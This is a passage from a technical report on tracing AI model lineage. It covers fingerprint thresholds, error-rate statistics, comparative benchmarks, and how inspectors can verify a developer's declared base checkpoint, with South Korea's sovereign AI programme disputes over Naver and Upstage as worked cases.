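The cosines identified both parents every time, but they don't give the proportions of the merge. Each parent contributed half of the first model, yet the cosines were 0.976 for ImageNet and 0.192 for DINO. This is probably because the ImageNet model's weights form a much longer vector than DINO's, so they dominate the direction of the average. The ratios in the three rows fit this explanation, with the ImageNet vector about five times as long as DINO's and 1.6 times as long as MAE's. To recover the proportions, the examiner has to divide each cosine by the length of that parent's weight vector before comparing them.

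<!-- Note to the editor: the research turned up no newer work dedicated to ordering checkpoints; the use of the palimpsest test for direction is an inference from that method. No independent replication of the Rio 3.5 fit was found, and it is not known whether IplanRIO has since uploaded the final model. The rounding estimate and the alternative histories ruled out by α and the cosine are the author's own calculations. -->

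## Setting a threshold and estimating the error rate

The cosine of 0.99 in the Rio dispute left little doubt that the models were related. Many similarity scores are closer to the range of unrelated models, so the examiner has to set a threshold above which a pair counts as related and estimate how often that rule is wrong. The false-positive rate is the share of independent pairs that the test calls related, and the miss rate is the share of descendants that it fails to find. Raising the threshold lowers the false-positive rate but raises the miss rate.

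### From a score to a verdict

To set the threshold, the examiner scores control pairs and picks a value above the scores of nearly all the independent pairs and below those of as many known descendants as possible. The examiner then measures the error rates on separate pairs. Measuring them on the original pairs would make the test look more accurate than it is, because the threshold is partly fitted to chance features of those pairs.

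The scores that Zeng and colleagues published for AWM show how much this can matter. Among their 45 independent pairs of models with about 13 billion weights, the highest similarity was 0.8%. An examiner who set the threshold there would have seen no false positives. But four of the 45 independent pairs of 7-billion-weight models scored 0.9% or more, so the same threshold would have wrongly flagged 9% of them. (Nearly all of AWM's known descendants score far higher, so in practice there is room for a safer threshold.)

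The same problem affects every other setting that a designer tunes. He and colleagues had to decide how many singular values of each gate matrix to keep. On their first 29 pairs, keeping either 64 or 128 separated related from unrelated pairs perfectly. On the larger set of 120 pairs, with the false-positive rate capped at 1%, the version with 64 found 83% of the related pairs and the version with 128 found only 43%. The larger set had only 90 unrelated pairs, so a single false positive would have exceeded the cap. Both percentages therefore depend on the score of a single unrelated pair.

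The safest way to divide the controls is by model family, not by pair. If Llama-2-7B appears in both the pairs that set the threshold and the pairs that test it, any peculiarity of that model affects both sets.

### A proved error rate and a measured one

The first test of Zhu and colleagues, which shuffles or matches hidden units, doesn't need this procedure. Its p-values are proved valid if one of the two models meets the assumptions about training, so an examiner who calls two models related only when p is at most 0.001 has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of wrongly flagging an independent pair. Control pairs serve only to check the assumptions and the code.

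A score has no such guarantee if the only evidence for it is that it separated the pairs someone tested. Its false-positive rate is estimated from that sample, and the estimate applies to new models only as far as they resemble the sample. Zhu and colleagues' second test is an intermediate case because it has no proof but performed well on independent pairs.

Before relying on a p-value, the examiner has to check which hypothesis it tests. For example, the next-token test of Nikolić and colleagues gives valid p-values, but not for the hypothesis that two models are independent.

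### What 90 pairs without an error can show

AWM made no false positives on its 90 independent pairs. This doesn't mean that its false-positive rate is zero. If the true rate is f and the pairs are independent of one another, the probability of seeing no errors is (1 − f)⁹⁰. The largest f that still leaves a 5% chance of this is

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/90) = 0.033

A true error rate of up to about 3.3% is therefore compatible with the result at 95% confidence. When no errors are observed, this upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of independent pairs. To support a claim that the rate is below 1%, the examiner needs about 300 independent pairs without an error, and a claim of below 0.1% requires about 3,000.

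But the 90 pairs are not independent, because they reuse the same 20 models, so one unusual model can cause several errors. In HuRef's scores for the 7-billion-weight models, six of the 45 pairs were above 6%, and five of those six included MPT-7B. With a threshold of 6%, a study that happened to leave out MPT-7B would have seen one error instead of six.

Face recognition has the same difficulty, since a test set compares each photograph with many others. Fogliato, Patil and Perona (2023), in *Confidence Intervals for Error Rates in 1:1 Matching Tasks*, found that intervals which ignore the reuse can be much too narrow. The formula they recommend estimates how many independent comparisons the data are worth, with a minimum of half the number of items, which is how many pairs one could form without using any item twice. When a test makes no errors, the data can't show how strongly errors would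 cluster, so the cautious choice is that minimum. Twenty models form ten such pairs, and

1 − 0.05^(1/10) = 0.26

The upper bound on the error rate rises from 3.3% to 26%, or to 28% with the recommended formula, the Wilson interval. This is a pessimistic estimate, and the right figure is probably much lower, but 90 pairs from 20 models aren't enough on their own to support a claim of a near-zero error rate.

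Many studies have fewer controls. *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026), which compares internal directions linked to refusing requests, checked for false matches among eight independently trained models. All the similarities were close to zero, but eight models form only 28 pairs, so the simple bound on the false positive rate is 10%. Counting only four non-overlapping pairs raises it to 53%. The study also identified the family of 76 derived models with 100% accuracy, but the method always named the most similar of six base models, and all 76 came from one of those six. This test provides no evidence about false positives, because the method would also have assigned a model from a seventh family to one of the six.

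### Why a large z-score is not a probability

The error count doesn't reflect how far apart the two groups' scores are. With AWM, an examiner could set the threshold at 10%, more than six times the highest independent score, and still find 59 of the 60 descendants. This margin is evidence, but turning it into a probability requires an assumption about how often independent pairs score unusually high.

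Llama 3.2 1B has an AWM z-score of 12. If the scores of independent pairs followed a normal distribution, the chance of a score that high would be about 2 in 10³³, but the controls don't fit that distribution. The highest of the 90 control scores is about four standard deviations above the mean, which a normal distribution would produce about once in 30,000 pairs. That score came from two versions of OpenLLaMA, so a common developer and recipe may have raised it.

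Cantelli's inequality gives a limit that holds for any distribution. The probability of lying at least z standard deviations above the mean is at most

1 / (1 + z²)

For a z-score of 12, this limit is 1/145, or 0.7%. For the z-score of 355 that ordinary fine-tunes receive, it is about 1 in 126,000, which is still strong evidence, although a normal distribution would give a far smaller probability. These limits also assume that the examiner knows the true mean and standard deviation, but 20 models give only rough estimates of both.

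### When few suspects are descendants

A low false-positive rate doesn't guarantee that most accusations are right. Suppose an examiner tests 10,000 models against a base, and 1% of them descend from it. If the test detects every descendant and has a 1% false-positive rate, it flags all 100 descendants and 99 of the 9,900 other models. Only about half of the 199 accusations are correct.

In general, if a share π of the suspects are descendants, the test finds a share t of them, and the false-positive rate is f, then the share of correct accusations is

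πt / (πt + (1 − π)f)

He and colleagues reported a t of 90% and an f of 4.44% on their 120 pairs. At those rates, and again with 1% true descendants, only 17% of accusations would be correct.

A flag is much more likely to be correct if there was already a good reason to suspect descent. If an unusual shared skill or a leaked identifier makes descent as likely as not, the test with a 1% false-positive rate is right about 99% of the time when it flags the model. The reason has to be separate from the similarity score. If someone noticed a model only because it topped a similarity ranking, its prior probability of descent should be the same as for a model picked at random from the whole ranking.

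### Searching many candidates

An examiner who doesn't know which base a suspect checkpoint descends from may compare the checkpoint with every plausible base. With 1,000 unrelated candidates and a 1% false-positive rate per comparison, the examiner would get ten false matches on average. If the errors were independent, the chance of getting none would be 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the acceptable overall error rate by the number of comparisons. To keep the chance of any false match at or below 5%, each of the 1,000 comparisons must meet a threshold of 0.05/1,000 = 0.00005. The correction works even when the comparisons depend on each other, as when the catalogue contains many fine-tunes of one base.

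Tests with proven p-values can easily reach 0.00005. The version that uses random shuffles needs at least 19,999 of them, while the matching version reaches far lower values without extra computation. For a similarity score without a proof, the examiner would need about 60,000 independent control pairs with no errors to show an error rate that low. No published study has used nearly that many, and He and colleagues list accidental matches in large registries among the problems that need further work. A more realistic plan is to use the search to find candidates, then test the few that remain with a different kind of evidence.

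*One Token Is Enough* (2026) ran a behavioural test on 165 commercially served models. It asked them for one-word answers, such as a random number between 1 and 100, in four languages, and compared how often each model gave each answer. At the threshold where the false-match and miss rates were equal, both were 7.3%. Comparing one service with the other 164 at that threshold would produce about 12 false matches. The study also found a flagship model under a proprietary brand whose answers it couldn't distinguish from those of an open-weight Qwen model. That match is worth investigating, but a search this large is likely to produce a few matches by coincidence.

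Trying several methods on one pair of models can also raise the chance of a false accusation. If an accuser runs five fingerprints, each with a 1% false-positive rate, and publishes only the highest result, that chance can reach 5%.

### Independent comparisons of the methods

Most published error rates come from the people who designed the method. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) built a common benchmark, LeaFBench, in *SoK* ("systematisation of knowledge"). They collected or constructed 149 instances from seven base models in the Qwen, Llama, Mistral, Gemma and TinyLlama families, with 1.1 to 14 billion weights. The instances cover 13 techniques, some of which change the weights, such as fine-tuning, compression and merging, while the rest change only how the model runs, such as hidden instructions or access to a document search. Comparing each instance with 13 source models gives 1,937 pairs.

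| Method | What it compares | AUC | Descendants found at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviations (Yoon and colleagues) | Attention weights | 0.995 | 99% |
| HuRef | Products of weight matrices | 0.994 | 94% |
| REEF | Activations | 0.896 | 63% |
| Gradient | Training gradients | 0.798 | 37% |
| TRAP | Answers to specially optimised prompts | 0.712 | 23% |
| MET | Distribution of answers | 0.654 | 36% |
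| LLMmap | Answers to selected questions | 0.632 | 25% |
| SEF | Average meaning of answers | 0.581 | 28% |

The two methods that read the weights, HuRef and the comparison of standard deviations, did best by a wide margin. Their AUCs were slightly lower on fine-tuned models, at about 0.98, and fell further on TinyLlama, to 0.937 for HuRef and 0.877 for the standard deviations. REEF's AUC fell to about 0.85 on fine-tuned, compressed and distilled models. The behavioural methods did especially badly when the source was a pretrained model rather than an instruction-tuned one. For example, LLMmap had an AUC of 0.810 when the source was the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B, but 0.257, far worse than guessing, when it was the pretrained version.

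Shao and colleagues also report accuracy, which is misleading here. SEF's accuracy was 88%, although its AUC was barely above chance. If the seven families are similar in size, about six in seven pairs are unrelated, so labelling every pair "unrelated" would give an accuracy of about 86%.

It is surprising that the standard-deviation fingerprint came first on LeaFBench, because when Chen and colleagues recomputed it, five independent pairs scored higher than Pangu and Qwen. It also did much worse in Zeng and colleagues' tests, where it found 75% of descendants at a 1% false-positive rate, and only 30% of those with long continued pretraining. The choice of pairs probably explains most of the difference. LeaFBench has no category for long continued pretraining, pruning or upcycling, and it has only seven base models, so there are few unrelated pairs that could happen to have similar curves.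 A near-perfect result on LeaFBench is therefore good evidence that a fingerprint works on ordinary fine-tunes, but weak evidence that it can settle a dispute like the one over Pangu.

The 2026 comparisons are smaller, and they come from groups promoting their own methods. Zhang and colleagues tested four earlier behavioural methods on their 770 pairs. None detected more than 19.4% of the related pairs at a 1% false-positive rate, and with pretrained sources all four had AUCs between 0.43 and 0.54. LLMmap, the only method in both benchmarks, had an overall AUC of 0.665, close to the 0.632 reported by Shao and colleagues. The weakness of older behavioural methods is therefore one of the better-established results in the field, though the 56 models in Zhang and colleagues' benchmark also have no more than 14 billion weights each.

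### Controls for mixture-of-experts models

Many of the disputed open-weight models, such as Solar Open and Rio, are mixtures of experts with 100 billion weights or more. Zeng and colleagues' independent pairs are all dense models, in which every token passes through all the weights. They tested mixtures of experts only as descendants, so their results show that AWM can recognise an upcycled model, but not how two independent mixtures of experts would score.

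Larger model size alone is unlikely to cause false positives in an entry-by-entry comparison. Cosine similarity varies less by chance as matrices grow, and AWM's independent pairs scored lower on average at 13 billion weights than at 7 billion.

Shared recipes are a bigger concern, particularly for fingerprints that reduce each matrix to one number. Chen and colleagues found that Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models, which share a developer but differ in architecture and pretraining data, had an average Trace score of 0.479, compared with 0.311 for independent pairs. Developers of large mixtures of experts often borrow settings from one another, as Upstage did, so a threshold based on dense models from unrelated teams could be too low for their models.

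Experts have no natural order, so a method that compares them must first match each expert in one model to its counterpart in the other. With 128 experts per layer in both models, there are 16,384 possible pairings. If chance scores are roughly normal, the highest will typically be about four standard deviations above the average. The controls must go through the same search, or their scores will be too low for a fair comparison.

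Few independently trained models of this size are available as controls, and ten of them would provide only five non-overlapping pairs. This is a strong reason to prefer a p-value whose validity has been proved. The proof by Zhu and colleagues covers the hidden units of a feed-forward component, and it should apply equally to those of a single expert if the examiner corrects for the number of experts compared.

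### Deliberate disguise

The miss rates above come mostly from public models whose developers had no reason to hide which base model they used. They are weak evidence of how often a test would miss a model whose developer wants to hide its origin, because that developer can choose changes to evade the test.

Test designers cover some deliberate changes. AWM allows for reordering, sign changes, rescaling and some rotations, and Zeng and colleagues tested it after six kinds of further training. Shao and colleagues included two simple manipulations of a service's inputs and outputs. But Zhang and colleagues assume that the provider doesn't adapt the model or the service to the test, and He and colleagues leave merging and adversarial fine-tuning to future work.

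A mathematical proof of invariance applies to every change of the kind it describes, while an experiment tests only the changes the team tried. Neither shows that a test resists a change nobody has considered. An examiner's report that calls a fingerprint "robust" should therefore list the transformations that were proved or tested, because the claim covers only those.

This limit mainly affects negative results. If the developer had a motive to hide descent, a low similarity score is weaker evidence of independence than the measured miss rate suggests. Tests with provably valid p-values have the same weakness, because the proof limits false positives but not misses.

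## Checking a developer's declared base checkpoint

Suppose a developer tells an inspector that it made model F by training base model B with reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. The developer also says that B is an ordinary pretrained model with no reinforcement learning on agent tasks, in which a model works through many steps with tools such as a web browser or a command line. The inspector may care because a licence, a subsidy or a safety rule depends on how F got its abilities. The developer has made four claims, and a lineage test can support only some of them.

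### Four claims in one declaration

| Claim | Support from a lineage test | A result that would contradict it |
|---|---|---|
| Descent: F descends from B | Strong | F and B look independent, with no sign of disguise |
| Completeness: nothing undeclared lies between B and F | Only against models the inspector holds | F contains the changes of another fine-tune of B |
| Base history: B is what the developer says it is | None | B matches a model that its stated history excludes |
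| Training: only the declared training took place | None | F differs from B far more than the declared training can explain |

Lineage tests work best for checking the descent claim. If matching hidden units gives the lowest p-value the test can report, F and B are related beyond reasonable doubt. The direction of descent may still be uncertain, depending on where the inspector got B.

To check whether the developer omitted an intermediate model, the inspector subtracts B's weights from F's and looks for another model's changes in the difference, as Nex-AGI did with Rio 3.5. If none of 200 public fine-tunes of B matches, the inspector can probably rule out those 200, but not a private checkpoint. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, note that open-weight models often go through many stages of modification and redistribution,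 so such an omission is realistically possible.

A comparison of F with B can't support the claim about B's history, because both models contain that history. Let A be an earlier checkpoint, u the change from A to B, and v the change from B to F. Then

B = A + u, F = A + u + v, F − B = v

Any undisclosed reinforcement learning that B went through is part of u, which cancels. Comparing B with A would reveal u, but the inspector would then have to ask which training produced u and what happened before A.

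The same problem affects the training claim, because v is the sum of all the changes after B, declared or not. The size of v can contradict a declaration. For example, an AWM similarity of 90% would be hard to explain by reinforcement learning alone. But a small v doesn't show that only the declared training took place, since a short undeclared run would also change the weights very little.

### Public and private bases

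Suppose B is a Qwen model that Alibaba published, along with the hash of its file, before the developer started training. The inspector downloads the file, checks its hash and compares its weights with F's. The file is a fixed reference because the developer can't have made it from F or altered it for the inspection.

The hash has to identify the exact file, because one repository can hold several versions of a model, as Altaf found with OLMo 2. F might descend from a different public version of the same Qwen model, which the inspector can also download and test. F could descend from an unreleased ancestor of B, rather than from B itself, only if the developer had access to Alibaba's private checkpoints.

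If the developer itself published B, the date still shows that B was not made from F. But the developer also has B's earlier checkpoints and could have started F from one of those.

A private base that the developer hands over at the inspection leaves more possibilities open. Suppose its cosine similarity with F is 0.990. If B is the parent, and the change is at right angles to B's weights, F has moved by about 14% of their length. If F and B are siblings that each moved 10% away from a common ancestor, at right angles to it and to each other, their cosine is

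1 / (√(1 + 0.1²) × √(1 + 0.1²)) = 1/1.01 = 0.990

If the developer made B by training F further, a 14% change again gives a score of 0.990. The examiner's score is the same for all three histories, and tests of direction such as kurtosis are too unreliable to distinguish them.

This matters most when the true parent had training that the developer wants to hide. The developer could supply a sibling that never had this training, and F would still match it closely. The inspector might then examine the sibling thoroughly, find nothing wrong, and still learn nothing about F's true parent.

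### Records that fill the gap

The developer can commit to a private base checkpoint by giving the inspector its hash before training starts. The usual hash function, SHA-256, turns a file of any size into 64 characters, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. The inspector doesn't need to see the weights until the developer hands them over, perhaps months later, and can then check that the file's hash matches the original.

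The developer should also submit hashes of the training code, the settings and a list of the data. Settings are short enough to guess, so the developer adds a long random string before hashing them and reveals the string later. The inspector also needs to count the hashes, because a developer could otherwise submit hashes of ten possible bases and later reveal only the most convenient one.

A hash shows that a file existed by a certain date, but the developer could already have finished the training by then. To establish an earliest date, the inspector can choose a random number on the day training is due to begin and require the developer to use it to shuffle the data. The inspector can then use the training-order test from *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* to check whether F reflects that order, which nobody could have known before that day. A positive result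 would show that the shuffled run influenced F, although F might also have had other training.

Intermediate checkpoints help show what happened between B and F. The developer hashes each one when saving it and includes the previous entry's hash in the new entry, so that nobody can later insert or replace a checkpoint without changing every hash after it. The inspector measures how far the weights move from each checkpoint to the next. A merge like the one in Rio would appear as a sudden jump towards another model.

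To find out whether the declared data produced those movements, the inspector needs to repeat some of the training. The weights alone are not enough for this. Most developers use Adam or a close variant of it, which updates a weight θ roughly as follows:

new θ = θ − η m / (√v + ε)

Here η is the learning rate, ε is a tiny constant, and m and v are running averages of the gradient and its square. (This v is unrelated to the earlier one.) Two runs with the same weights and the same next batch of data will update their weights differently if their m and v differ. The developer therefore has to save these averages, the exact order of the data and the random seeds.

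In reinforcement learning, the model produces much of its own training data, so the record must also contain the model's attempts and their rewards. The inspector can rerun the grader on a sample of the attempts and check that the saved checkpoint assigns them the recorded probabilities. For agent tasks, the inspector also needs the software environment the model acted in, because a website or program may have changed since training.

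### Repeating part of the training

The inspector loads a checkpoint, repeats the recorded training steps and compares the result with the next checkpoint. The two rarely match exactly, because computers round their sums and different hardware may add the same numbers in a different order. With 8 significant bits, 256 + 1 rounds back to 256, so adding 1 twice still gives 256, but adding the two 1s together first gives 258. Training usually uses higher precision for sums, but smaller differences of the same kind still build up over many steps.

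The inspector therefore has to allow some difference. Repeating a segment several times on different machines shows how large rounding differences normally are. The permitted difference should be just above that level and well below the change an undisclosed training run would cause.

The first few training steps after B are especially worth repeating. If the developer actually started from B′, a version of B with some undisclosed reinforcement learning, a rerun from B will differ from the next checkpoint by about as much as B differs from B′. This difference may be small, but over a few steps rounding differences have little time to grow large enough to obscure it. This only works if the developer saves a checkpoint soon after the start.

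Random samples of the later segments are good at finding widespread fabrication. If a share q of the segments are false and the inspector repeats n of them, the chance of finding at least one is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

With q = 5% and n = 60, the chance of detection is about 95%. But if the developer hid an extra run in just one of 1,000 segments, 60 random choices would find it only 6% of the time. The inspector should therefore also repeat the segments with unusually large changes, and choose the random ones only after the developer has submitted the whole record.

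Upstage's technical report on Solar Open provides figures for estimating how much computing this check would take. The company planned to train on 20 trillion tokens in three months with 480 NVIDIA B200 chips. Repeating a segment of one thousandth of that run would take the same machines about 2.2 hours, so repeating 60 segments would take between five and six days, or 6% of the original computing.

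The developer would also need to store the checkpoints. The weights take up about 205 gigabytes at 16 bits each, but a checkpoint that can restart the training typically also holds Adam's two averages and a more precise copy of the weights, which together add 12 bytes per weight. That makes about 1.4 terabytes per checkpoint, or 1.4 petabytes for 1,000 of them. With only 100 checkpoints, the developer would need a tenth of the storage, but each segment would take ten times as long to repeat.

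### Proof-of-learning and proof-of-training-data

Hengrui Jia and colleagues introduced this kind of record in 2021 and called it proof-of-learning. The developer saves checkpoints, the training settings, the order of the data and hashes of the data. A verifier repeats selected steps, prioritizing the largest updates, and accepts a step if the result is close enough to the saved checkpoint. If training started from another model, the developer also has to supply that model's record, and so on back to random starting weights. An inspector checking a base's history would have to ask for the same chain of records.

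Dami Choi, Yonadav Shavit and David Duvenaud proposed proof-of-training-data in 2023. It also starts with a full record of the data, code and checkpoints, but adds a check based on memorisation. A checkpoint should predict the data it has just trained on slightly better than comparable data it hasn't reached yet. If the record lists data that wasn't used in training, this advantage should be missing. The verifier only has to run the checkpoints on samples of text, which takes far less compute than training.

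Researchers have since tried to remove the need for a tolerance. In 2024, Megha Srivastava, Simran Arora and Dan Boneh described a way for the developer to record its rounding decisions, so a verifier with different hardware can reproduce the training exactly. Others have worked on cryptographic proofs of training that keep the data and weights secret, though these take much more computation than the training itself. Researchers have also constructed false records that pass some of the published checks, so passing is strong evidence only if the inspector has other reasons to trust the record, such as hashes submitted in advance.

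These checks require preparation, because a developer that didn't save its optimiser averages or data order can't recreate them after an accusation. For most existing models, an inspector therefore has only the final weights, some logs and perhaps a few checkpoints.

### South Korea's sovereign AI programme

South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT has had to judge declarations like these. It funds computing and data for teams building a domestic foundation model. Upstage's entry was Solar Open. Digital Today, a Korean technology news site, reports that the project notice asked for models developed in Korea from design through pretraining and excluded fine-tunes of foreign models. In effect, every team was declaring that its model started from random weights.

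The ministry judged originality by three criteria. The technical criterion was that the team had designed and trained the model itself from start to finish. The policy criterion was that Korea could keep developing and operating the model without outside control or restrictive licences. The ethical criterion was that the team disclosed what it had used and complied with the licences. A team could use open-source material, but it had to at least initialise and train the weights itself.

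Teams may not have known about this minimum when they began. AJP's *Korea's indigenous AI model project faces debate over use of open-source components* (2026) reported on January 14 that some in the industry said the guidelines did not explicitly require development from scratch without any external components. The ministry was still declining to say whether it required this, and announced its decision the next day.

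### The decision on Naver

Naver Cloud's entry used encoders, separate networks that turn images or sound into vectors the language model can process. AJP reports that Naver acknowledged using the vision encoder from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL 32B, including its weights. The licence allowed this. An analysis had found a cosine similarity of 99.5% between the two companies' encoders.

On January 15, 2026, the ministry eliminated Naver. According to The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* (2026), the ministry found that Naver had not met the minimum originality requirement of training with newly initialised weights. Digital Today reports that Naver's scores were among the top four, and the ministry had originally planned to advance four teams. Naver accepted the decision and did not try to rejoin.

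The inspectors didn't need a lineage test to discover the reuse. The Asia Business Daily's *Fate Determined by Originality Criteria* (2026) reports that, according to Ryu Je-myung, the vice minister in charge, Naver's own technical report mentioned the encoders. Naver argued that it had its own encoder and that the borrowed part was minor, but it submitted this explanation after the evaluation had started, and the ministry did not consider it. So the two sides mostly disagreed about what "from scratch" covered, which they could have settled before anyone trained a model.

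What Naver did with the encoder's weights is less clear. Digital Today quotes Jeong Haedong, a project manager at a government research-planning institute, as saying that Naver used the encoder "in a frozen state", meaning that training left its weights unchanged. But Digital Today's *Government to add one elite team in homegrown foundation model project* says that Naver fine-tuned some of the weights.

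The 99.5% cosine similarity fits fine-tuning better than a frozen copy. A frozen copy would have a cosine of 1 with the original, or very slightly less after a change of number format, while 0.995 corresponds to a change with a norm about 10% that of the original weights. The analysis may also have used a different Qwen encoder for comparison, since AJP mentions only "the Qwen series". Comparing the stored numbers with those in the exact Qwen release would quickly show whether the encoder was frozen or fine-tuned. Either way, the encoder started with Alibaba's weights, so the ministry's minimum condition was not met.

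### Upstage's records and the ministry's review

Upstage denied any reuse, so its case depended more on records. As the earlier calculation showed, the high similarity between the normalisation scales of Solar Open and GLM-4.5-Air was weak evidence against this denial. KoreaTechDesk reports that the company presented training logs, checkpoints and loss curves at the January 2 session. Its chief executive, Kim Sung-hoon, said that the model had started with "blank parameters".

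The loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token. A randomly initialized model spreads its predictions roughly evenly over Solar Open's 196,608 tokens, so its loss should start near ln 196,608, or about 12.2. Upstage's curves began high and fell gradually, as expected when training from scratch. However, a model that reused GLM's inner layers with new embeddings could also start with a high loss. It would probably improve much faster, so the shape of the curve over the first few billion tokens is more informative than the starting point.

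The declared training run must also be feasible on the declared hardware. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per active weight per token. Solar Open uses 12 billion of its weights for each token, so training it on 20 trillion tokens takes about 1.4 × 10²⁴ operations. Doing this in 90 days on 480 chips requires each chip to average about 390 trillion operations per second, roughly a sixth of a B200's peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic. Upstage could therefore have done the training it described with the machines it had.

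But someone could write a log or a curve without doing the training. Such a record becomes much stronger evidence if an inspector runs the saved checkpoints, reproduces the recorded losses and repeats part of the training from one of those checkpoints. KoreaTechDesk's account doesn't mention anyone outside Upstage doing this.

The ministry planned an additional check of Solar Open before its decision. KoreaTechDesk reports that the ministry judged originality by evidence such as random initialisation and a complete training history. According to The Korea Times, ten outside experts examined all the teams' technical reports and training logs. Upstage advanced with LG AI Research and SK Telecom. The news reports of the decision give no separate finding on Solar Open, and do not say which checks the panel made or how certain it was.

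### Later rounds of the programme

The ministry promised to define "from scratch" more precisely for the second round. Digital Today found that the teams had started work before it did so. By June it had consulted the industry on the criteria, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Can the Four Dokpamo Challengers Overcome Originality Controversy and Surge Ahead?*

In the August evaluation, another panel of ten outside experts scored the teams and checked whether they met the minimum standard of originality (서, 2026, *독파모 2차 세부 평가 공개…SKT·LG 각각 2개 분야 1위*). LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage advanced, while the ministry eliminated Motif Technologies, which had joined after the first round (Lee, 2026, *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*). The ministry expects to choose two finalists in February 2027 (Lee, 2026, *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign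 model project*).

That round also led to a dispute about undeclared training. Some people in the industry said an American data company had approached the teams with training material meant to raise their scores on particular benchmarks. The ministry answered that Artificial Analysis, the company whose benchmark it used, had found no evidence of systematic memorisation or overfitting. But Artificial Analysis sees only the answers a model returns, as an industry source told 서 (2026) for *과기정통부, '벤치맥싱' 논란에 독파모 3차 평가 보완 검토…"벤치마크 비중 낮춰야*. Those answers can show suspicious patterns but can't establish what data and methods a team used.

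### What weight ancestry leaves out

Even a complete and correct weight history can omit most of the models that influenced a checkpoint. For example, Upstage trained Solar Open on 20 trillion tokens, including 4.5 trillion synthetic tokens that it says it produced partly with the help of other models. Solar Open's weights don't have to descend from any of those models.

In *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?*, Adhikesaven, Sun and Min (2026) tried to trace such influences. Their system, ModSleuth, uses an AI agent to read technical reports, model descriptions, dataset pages and code, then does the same for every model and dataset mentioned there. They applied it to four well-documented releases: Olmo 3, Nemotron 3 Super, SmolLM3 and the research agent DR Tulu. A second AI model checked each dependency against the cited sources.

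| Type of dependency | Verified links | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | 813 | 49% |
| Generating, filtering or otherwise processing that data | 350 | 21% |
| Evaluation and experiments that guided development | 360 | 22% |
| Borrowed methods | 103 | 6% |
| Weights | 28 | 2% |

The shares show that few of the documented dependencies involve weights, but they don't measure how strongly each dependency influenced the models. One weight link can pass on billions of trained parameters, while a filter may have removed only a few documents. ModSleuth finds only documented dependencies, so the true number is probably higher.

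Some of the chains are long. SmolLM3 trained on FineMath, a collection of mathematical web pages selected by a classifier trained on ratings from Llama-3-70B-Instruct. Llama therefore influenced which pages SmolLM3 trained on, though SmolLM3's description doesn't list it as a source. Llama 3's licence restricts the use of the model's outputs to improve other models, and Adhikesaven and colleagues consider it an open question whether that restriction covers such ratings.

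The Olmo 3 RL-Zero models were also influenced by models that contributed no weights to them. They were trained directly from the base, but Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct had rewritten some of the code in that base's midtraining data, and Qwen3-32B judged answers during reinforcement learning when there was no automatic way to check them.

A developer could truthfully declare that a base had no reinforcement learning on agent tasks, even if the base was trained to imitate transcripts from another model that had such training. The base might still have learned much of the same behaviour. If the inspector cares about the behaviour, the declaration should cover training on agent transcripts as well as reinforcement learning.

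An incomplete list of these influences may be an honest mistake. Adhikesaven and colleagues found some dependencies that the developers hadn't known about. They also tried to trace one model's history by hand, and their list was still incomplete after many hours.

### From request to verdict

An inspection could go as follows.

1. The inspector asks the developer to state the four claims separately and define terms such as "from scratch". The developer supplies hashes of F, B and every checkpoint in between, and lists the other models that contributed weights or training data. The inspector sets the tests and thresholds before seeing the results.
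2. The inspector checks the hashes, and finds out when and where somebody first published or lodged each one. If F runs as a service, the inspector also compares the service's token probabilities with those of the supplied file, since the developer may have handed over a different model.
3. To test descent, the inspector matches the hidden units of F and B, using the version that survives shuffling if there is any reason to suspect disguise. AWM or a similar score then shows how much the weights have changed. If the developer could have supplied a sibling, the inspector also needs an older checkpoint or a rerun of the first training steps.
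4. The inspector subtracts B from F and looks for the changes made by other known fine-tunes of B, correcting for the number of models tried.
5. The inspector examines B in the same way, going back to a public fixed reference or to random starting weights. The developer can supply the seed and code that produced the random weights, so that the inspector can generate them again.
6. The inspector checks that the training record runs from B to F without a gap, compares the declared computing with the hardware, and repeats the selected segments.
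7. The inspector gives a separate verdict on each claim and lists the files, tests and thresholds behind it.

The four possible verdicts need fixed meanings, or readers will take "consistent with" to mean "confirmed". The following wordings use invented results.

| Verdict | When it applies | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | The evidence would be very unlikely if the claim were false, and the inspector has excluded the realistic alternatives | "We confirm that F descends from B. The hidden-unit test gave a p-value below 10⁻¹⁰⁰. Another company published B before F's training began, and F matches no other public version better." |
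| Consistent with | A check could have contradicted the claim but didn't, and another history would give the same result | "Our results are consistent with the claim that B had no reinforcement learning on agent tasks. B matched none of the 40 agent models we tested, but a private training run would give the same result." |
| Contradicted | The evidence would be very unlikely if the claim were true, and the inspector has excluded a wrong file or a technical error | "Our results contradict the claim that nothing undeclared lies between B and F. F contains about 57% of the change from B to model N, with a cosine of 0.99." |
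| Undetermined | The inspector could not make any check capable of contradicting the claim | "We could not determine whether only the declared training took place. The developer did not keep the data order or the optimiser averages, which we would need to repeat the training." |

If a developer has lost its records, the verdict should be "undetermined", because missing records alone don't contradict its claim. If the developer has records but refuses to hand them over, the inspector should report the refusal next to the verdict. The inspector can confirm the training claim only if the record has no gaps and the repeated segments match. Even then, the verdict should give the share of segments repeated and the smallest hidden run that the checks would probably have found.

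By these standards, the evidence on Rio 3.5 confirms that it descends from Qwen and shows that IplanRIO's original declaration was incomplete. Naver's acknowledgement contradicts the claim that every part of its model started from new weights. The public evidence on Solar Open is consistent with a random start. The correlations that Upstage reported would have revealed a light fine-tune of GLM, but they would not reveal descent from a model that nobody compared with Solar Open.

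<!-- Note to the editor: no source page covers proof-of-learning, proof-of-training-data, their later work (including Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) or their weaknesses; those accounts rest on general knowledge and need checking, as does the B200 peak speed. The cost, storage, loss and hardware estimates are the author's own calculations, as is the suggestion of combining an inspector's random number with the training-order test. The Korean account rests on news reports: no ministry page was found, and no separate ministry finding on Solar Open. -->
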